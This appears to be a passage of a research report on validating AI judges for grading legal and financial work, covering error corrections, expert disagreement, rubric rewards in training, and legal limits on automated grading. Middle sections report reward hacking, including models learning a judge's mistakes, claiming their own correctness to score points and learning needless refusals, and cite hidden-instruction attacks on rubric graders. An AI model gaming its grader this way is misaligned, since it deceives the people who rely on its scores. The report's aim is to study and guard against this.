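- **Average error, with and without its sign.** A judge that is three points too high on half the papers and three too low on the rest has an average signed error of zero but an average absolute error of three.
- **Expert agreement.** The report should give the experts' figures on the same answers and with the same measure.
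- **Results by category, and the worst errors.** Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures.
- **Sample sizes, ranges of uncertainty and versions.** These include the number of separate tasks and the exact judge model, prompt and rubric.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

A firm that knows how often its judge errs can correct the overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones, which is close to how GPT-5.4 performs on Legal Research Bench. Suppose it also passes 40% of 1,000 new answers.

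If *g* is the true share of good answers, the judge passes 90% of *g* and wrongly passes 20% of the rest:

0.40 = 0.90 × g + 0.20 × (1 − g)

Solving for *g* gives

g = (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 29%

So about 286 of the 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 257 of them and 143 of the 714 bad ones, so more than a third of its 400 passes are wrong. A firm can't tell from the correction which passes are wrong, so the correction helps it compare models but not decide whether to send a particular memo.

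Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening and similar tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The pass rate from this judge is too high when fewer than two-thirds of the answers are good and too low when more are. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 14 points in pass rate appears as about 10.

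The correction adds uncertainty because the firm has to estimate the two error rates from a limited number of expert grades. Suppose experts grade 200 answers chosen at random from the same source as the 1,000. They pass 60 and fail 140, and the judge passes 54 of the good ones and 28 of the bad ones, which gives the rates of 90% and 80%. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as

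variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × b(1 − b)/m_b + g² × a(1 − a)/m_a] / (a + b − 1)²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* new answers, *a* is the share of good answers it passes, and *b* is the share of bad answers it fails. *m_a* and *m_b* are the numbers of answers the experts found good and bad. With the numbers above, the 95% margin is about ±8.6 percentage points, so the true pass rate is probably between 20% and 37%. Ignoring the judge's mistakes would give 40% with a margin of only ±3 points, which is much more precise but almost certainly wrong.

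Grading more answers with the judge helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert sample. In this example, the bad answers contribute most of it, so extra expert grades would be most useful for bad answers. But the firm shouldn't find these by looking among answers the judge gave a failing grade, because that would fill the sample with bad answers the judge had caught and make the judge look stricter than it is.

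### Combining a few expert grades with many model grades

The experts passed 60 of the 200 answers they graded. Those grades alone give an estimated pass rate of 30%, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. This estimate is more precise than the corrected rate because the correction uses the expert grades only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out how many answers the experts passed.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worth using, assuming the judge can grade unlimited answers. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers needs to be right at least about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the corrected estimate beats the experts-only estimate when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for using the correction, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

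Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the experts' pass rate and adjusts it according to how the judge's grades on the expert sample differ from its grades on the other answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version called PPI++, which for pass rates is

estimate = experts' pass rate + w × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the expert sample)

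The judge passed 82 of the 200 answers in the expert sample, or 41%, and 40% of the others. This suggests that the experts happened to receive a slightly better batch, so the estimate should come down a little. The program chooses the weight *w* to minimise the variance, and here it is about 0.5:

30% + 0.5 × (40% − 41%) = 29.5%

The same data now give four estimates:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
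|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | ±3.0 |
| Experts alone | 30% | ±6.4 |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | 28.6% | ±8.6 |
| PPI++ | 29.5% | ±5.1 |

Here PPI++ gives about the same precision as 310 expert grades without a judge, so the judge saves the firm roughly 110 expert grades. The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts'. If the two were unrelated, the best weight would be close to zero and the firm would use the experts' pass rate.

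In exchange for this precision, PPI++ requires the expert sample to represent the answers being scored. Suppose the firm had deliberately chosen 100 good and 100 bad answers. The experts' pass rate would be 50%, and without reweighting, PPI++ would give about 41%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 29%, because the judge's error rates on good and bad answers don't depend on how many of each the sample contains. PPI++ therefore makes sense with a random sample, and the older correction makes sense when the expert grades come from a set with a different share of good answers.

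### Error rates that don't transfer

A judge's error rates can be measured once and reused in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every new model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on each model's answers. Suppose the rates above come from model A's memos, but model B writes more fluently and the judge fails only 60% of its bad memos instead of 80%. B's true pass rate is 20%, against A's 29%. The judge passes 50% of B's memos, and correcting that with A's error rates gives 43%. B then appears 14 points better than A, although it is actually 9 points worse. This error is larger than the one in the raw scores.

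Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The correction formula divides by a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, which is the share of good answers the judge passes plus the share of bad answers it fails, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

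| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. In that subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. A low J is a problem even when scoring a single model, because the correction formula divides by J. A one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes 1.4 points after correction when J is 0.70, but about 11 points when J is 0.09.

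Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with its range of uncertainty, and not using shared error rates when the difference between models is clearly not zero. A difference that could be zero doesn't justify sharing them either, because a small expert sample may miss a real difference. The firm needs expert grades for every model to check whether the models can share error rates, which removes much of the expected saving. When J is very low, it may make sense to find a better judge or leave the grading to experts.

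### When several grades are right

All these corrections assume that each answer has one true verdict. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that a fixed procedure resolves any disagreement. Some legal answers don't fit this assumption, because competent examiners can defend different grades.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary. People may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or consider several ratings reasonable but have to choose one. Forcing raters to choose one can lead a study to select the wrong AI judge, because people and models may choose differently among the same reasonable ratings.

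Suppose experts grade 200 memos and think 40 of them could reasonably pass or fail. Forced to choose, the experts fail all 40 out of caution. Judge X also fails them, while judge Y passes them. On the 160 clear memos, X is right 85% of the time and Y is right 95% of the time.

| Judge | Clear memos right | Match with forced verdicts | Match when both verdicts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 136 of 160 | 176 of 200 (88%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
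| Y | 152 of 160 | 152 of 200 (76%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |

X scores better on the forced verdicts, although Y makes far fewer real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters to select every rating they consider reasonable and compare the judge with that set. In their first experiment, on toxic online comments and five commercial models, the usual method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31%. The loss would be much smaller in a study with few borderline answers.

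In the Thai bar exam study, examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points, so a score of 5 was close to their average. If the study accepted only scores close to an individual examiner's, 1 and 7 would both count as right and 5 would count as wrong.

When experts can accept more than one grade for an answer, they may accept so many that almost any judge will match them. They should give a reason for each grade they accept, and the report should include the number of answers with more than one accepted grade. It can also show how much these answers affect the pass rate. If the experts agree that 50 of 200 memos pass and 130 fail, and consider the other 20 defensible either way, the pass rate is between 25% and 35% before accounting for random error.

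Sometimes the experts belong to groups with consistently different standards, such as litigators who want every argument in a memo and commercial lawyers who want only the decisive ones. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test. They suggest running the test within each group and requiring the judge to pass in every group. That takes at least three grades per answer from each group, so a firm with two groups would need at least six experts to read each memo.

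## Using model grades in training and in decisions about people

A validation study measures a grading model's mistakes on answers that were not written to get high grades from that model. Its results may no longer hold once the score becomes a target, because optimizing for the score will produce more of whatever the model overrates. This is known as Goodhart's law. Grades also need more checking when they are used to make decisions about people, who may have a legal right to a human decision.

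### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers more than others. In maths or coding, a program can often check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the method to open-ended questions and treats a simple check for the right answer as a rubric with one criterion. A typical round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task, often eight.
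2. A model judge checks each answer against the task's rubric.
3. Code turns the verdicts into a reward, usually with a weighted sum like PRBench's.
4. Code compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. The training program makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), a widely used method, the comparison in step 4 is

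advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four memos on the lease, and none compares the date of the tenant's email with the deadline, so each should score 0.5. One memo says that the landlord "received proper notice", and the judge wrongly gives it the 4 points out of 10 for comparing the dates. The rewards are now 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantages are 1.73 for that memo and −0.58 for the others. The judge's mistake therefore trains the model to write "proper notice" instead of checking the date. With correct verdicts, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from this group.

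The comparison also fails when every answer gets full marks. At one point in a training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of the tasks, so they could no longer be ranked by score. Some answers had earned high scores by including statements that they were correct.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected.

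| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, a rate that might have looked acceptable in a validation study.

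The wrong verdicts fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted a mention of a related topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often. PRBench's rule that each criterion must test exactly one thing should reduce the first kind.

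A judge's mistakes can also spread to questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The training set included 12 questions about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it still knew most of them.

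The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five AI judges caused much the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt. The study didn't cover legal reasoning, but it suggests that if an AI judge regularly rejects a defensible minority reading of a statute, a model trained on its verdicts might stop offering that reading.

Developers can look for these problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, that is a good reason to stop training, because a training judge that was always too generous by the same amount couldn't explain this.

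Using several model judges can help if the developer combines their scores carefully. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that a plain average of the judges' scores did no better in training than the best single judge's scores. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than using any single judge.

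### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions with its untrained version. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while the same kind of judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. These judges found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

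*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points, because training then rewards a model for collecting easy points that make up for a critical omission. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and gave it two scores. Coverage is based on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is based on criteria that physicians wrote and that were never used in training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

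| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained with separate criteria replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness about the same, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the criteria helped more. A group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In law, a group could combine the notice deadline, the comparison of dates and the conclusion, so that background on leases couldn't make up for overlooking the deadline. But even with grouping, appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model.

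Neither study had experts grade the answers as training went on. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as people typically agree with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to apply the physicians' criteria. These checks are more independent than the training reward but could share its mistakes. In a better test, experts would grade answers from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from.

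### Training models on law and finance

The results in law depend heavily on what the reward measures. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a formula instead of a model judge to reward Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%. The responses grew until they reached the length limit, which often cut off the final line where the answer should have been. It's unclear whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but a test with a higher length limit could show that.

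Rewarding a model for legal content worked better than rewarding it only for the correct court order. Lee and colleagues, who built the LEGIT issue trees, trained a small model to maximise its LEGIT score, which rose from 4.02 to 4.77 out of 10. Rewarding only the correct order raised the score to 4.31. The model trained on the issue trees also predicted the order more accurately than the model trained only to predict it. A model did the grading in both training and testing, so lawyers might see a smaller improvement.

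In finance, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trained a model to give advice and compared it with commercial models on a judge's rubric scores and on a statistical estimate of how much the advice would raise gross profit. The trained model came first on both measures, but the order of the other models differed between them. The study leaves evaluation by finance experts to future work, and higher gross profit doesn't show that advice suits the client.

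A rubric for retirement advice could have a similar weakness. Rewarding a model for mentioning an emergency fund would not correct GPT-5.2's poor use of savings after a job loss in the lifetime simulation described earlier. A reward based on how well the model maintains spending after a simulated job loss could correct this, although the model might then exploit gaps in the simulation.

### Prompts that fit one judge too closely

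A target can distort results even if the model itself doesn't change. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, revised the instructions for answering LEXam's law exam questions over six rounds. In each round, the answering model edited its instructions based on where it had lost points, and a program kept the highest-scoring version. The researchers did this once with a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, and once with a more lenient one, Qwen3-32B. They then had both judges grade answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over LEXam's original prompt, in points out of 100.

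| Answering model | Strict judge, prompt tuned to it | Strict judge, prompt tuned to lenient judge | Lenient judge, prompt tuned to it | Lenient judge, prompt tuned to strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

The prompts tuned to the strict judge overfitted. They still beat the original prompt, but when the lenient judge did the grading, they gained less than the prompts tuned to that judge. For three of the four models, they did worse than those prompts even when the strict judge did the grading. They contained narrow instructions, such as which articles of the criminal code to ignore in a defamation case. The lenient judge's feedback led to more general advice, such as setting out the legal basis before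 the analysis.

The study used only one judge of each kind, so it can't show that strictness caused the difference. It also had no human grades, so the higher scores may not mean better legal answers. Payzun and colleagues recommend changing judges periodically and having people check samples of the work. Before adopting a tuned prompt, a law firm could have its lawyers compare the new answers with the old ones.

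### Matching the use to the evidence

Nagl considers the evidence strongest for feedback on practice exams. A mistaken comment on a practice exam does limited harm, although a generous grade could make a student overconfident. Rubrics and individual feedback help students learn, but no study has shown that feedback written by a model improves learning in law. Students could also learn to satisfy the rubric without understanding the law.

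Comparing AI models is the other well-supported use, provided that experts wrote the rubrics and checked the judge. The comparison averages over many tasks, so one wrong verdict matters little. It becomes less reliable if developers train their models on the same criteria. PRBench's rubrics are public, so a model could score higher because it does better legal work or because it has practiced covering the kinds of points the rubrics list. A firm choosing a model can reduce this risk by testing models on its own tasks and keeping those tasks private.

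Using a model as a second reader in graded exams is promising but barely tested. A large gap between the two grades is a good reason for the professor to reread a script, since either grader could be wrong, as in the four US exams. A second reader that only flags gaps won't catch mistakes that the professor also makes.

No study supports letting a model decide grades for credit without an examiner. The Polish procurement judgments showed that a model can give high scores to work that experts fail for fundamental errors. Candidates also have a reason to manipulate the grader. Nagl cites a study in which 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded by hiding instructions in answers. Sending a client a legal memo or retirement plan that only a model has approved carries similar risks, and the client may be unable to spot a mistake.

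### What a human reviewer adds

Law professors who use AI for grading disagree about whether they or the AI should grade first. In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Daniel Schwarcz says professors should grade alone first and then use AI to look for discrepancies. Jack Graves of Syracuse University has the AI grade first and then spot-checks the grades.

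Seeing a model's grade first influences the grade a reviewer gives. Suppose an examiner would give a German law exam 3 points, one below the pass mark, but first sees a model's proposed grade of 7. If this moves the examiner only a quarter of the way towards the model's grade, the candidate passes with 4. Nagl therefore recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the model's grade. If they also write it down, the university can later check how often they changed their grade after seeing the model's, and whether the changes were right.

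A different weakness of spot-checking is that it can miss serious errors. If 5 of 100 scripts have seriously wrong grades and a professor rereads 20 at random, the sample has a 32% chance of including none of the five. Even if it does include one, the professor still has to recognise the mistake.

Nagl found no test of whether examiners correct a model's confident errors in legal grading. A university could run one by giving examiners some proposed grades with known errors and counting how many they correct. The test should include well-written answers with a fundamental legal mistake.

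A judge's confidence isn't enough to decide which cases need a person. If a judge makes ten serious errors and is confident in eight of them, a reviewer who sees only the uncertain cases can catch at most two. Nagl recommends flagging an answer, however confident the judge is, if any of these apply:

- The answer takes a path that the rubric doesn't cover.
- It contradicts itself.
- The judge couldn't apply a criterion.
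- A quotation check failed.
- The judge gave no credit where points were available.
- The grade is close to the pass mark.

In a graded German exam, the examiner must read the other scripts too. Even where the law allows selective review, it may not save much work. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human grading.

### Legal limits on automated grading

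Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. According to Nagl, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. If an examiner simply adopts a model's grade, that grade could also count as an automated decision. Human review has to be meaningful, but exactly what that requires is not yet settled in law.

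The EU AI Act classifies AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and ensure accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A university that uses such a system must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, keep logs and tell candidates about the system. Public universities must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

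The Act has an exception for some systems that only do preparatory work for a human evaluation, but Nagl thinks a tool that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify, because the proposal influences the decision. A university tool that gives feedback on practice work may also be high-risk, since the category isn't limited to exams for credit. A law firm's check of an AI-written client memo isn't an evaluation of learning outcomes.

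German examination law is stricter than Article 22. The examiner must personally read and independently evaluate each script, and a candidate's consent under the GDPR doesn't remove that duty. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the examiners themselves must reconsider the grade. Federal constitutional law allows a second examiner to see the first examiner's grade, so examiners aren't legally required to form their own view before seeing a model's grade, though doing so is good practice.

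### Responsibility for automated checks of financial advice

Financial firms remain responsible for their advice even if a model has checked it. In the EU, Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires an investment firm to assess whether its recommendations suit the client, and using an automated system to make them doesn't reduce that responsibility. In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Rule 3110 of the industry regulator FINRA also requires brokers to maintain a system of supervision, and it leaves final responsibility for that supervision with the firm.

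A model judge can help with this supervision by flagging missing information or advice that doesn't fit the client's stated goals. Its approval alone doesn't give the firm a reasonable basis for a recommendation, particularly if nobody has tested the judge on similar clients.

US bank regulators give little guidance on how to test these judges. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, note that the regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative AI. Firms still owe their clients separate duties. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard way for firms to state and test what an AI agent may do without approval. Under their proposal, a firm's claim that people control an agent fails if the approval logs show that those people accept its work reflexively. A firm could apply the same test to advisers who review plans that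 a model judge has passed, by checking how long each review took and how often the adviser changed anything.
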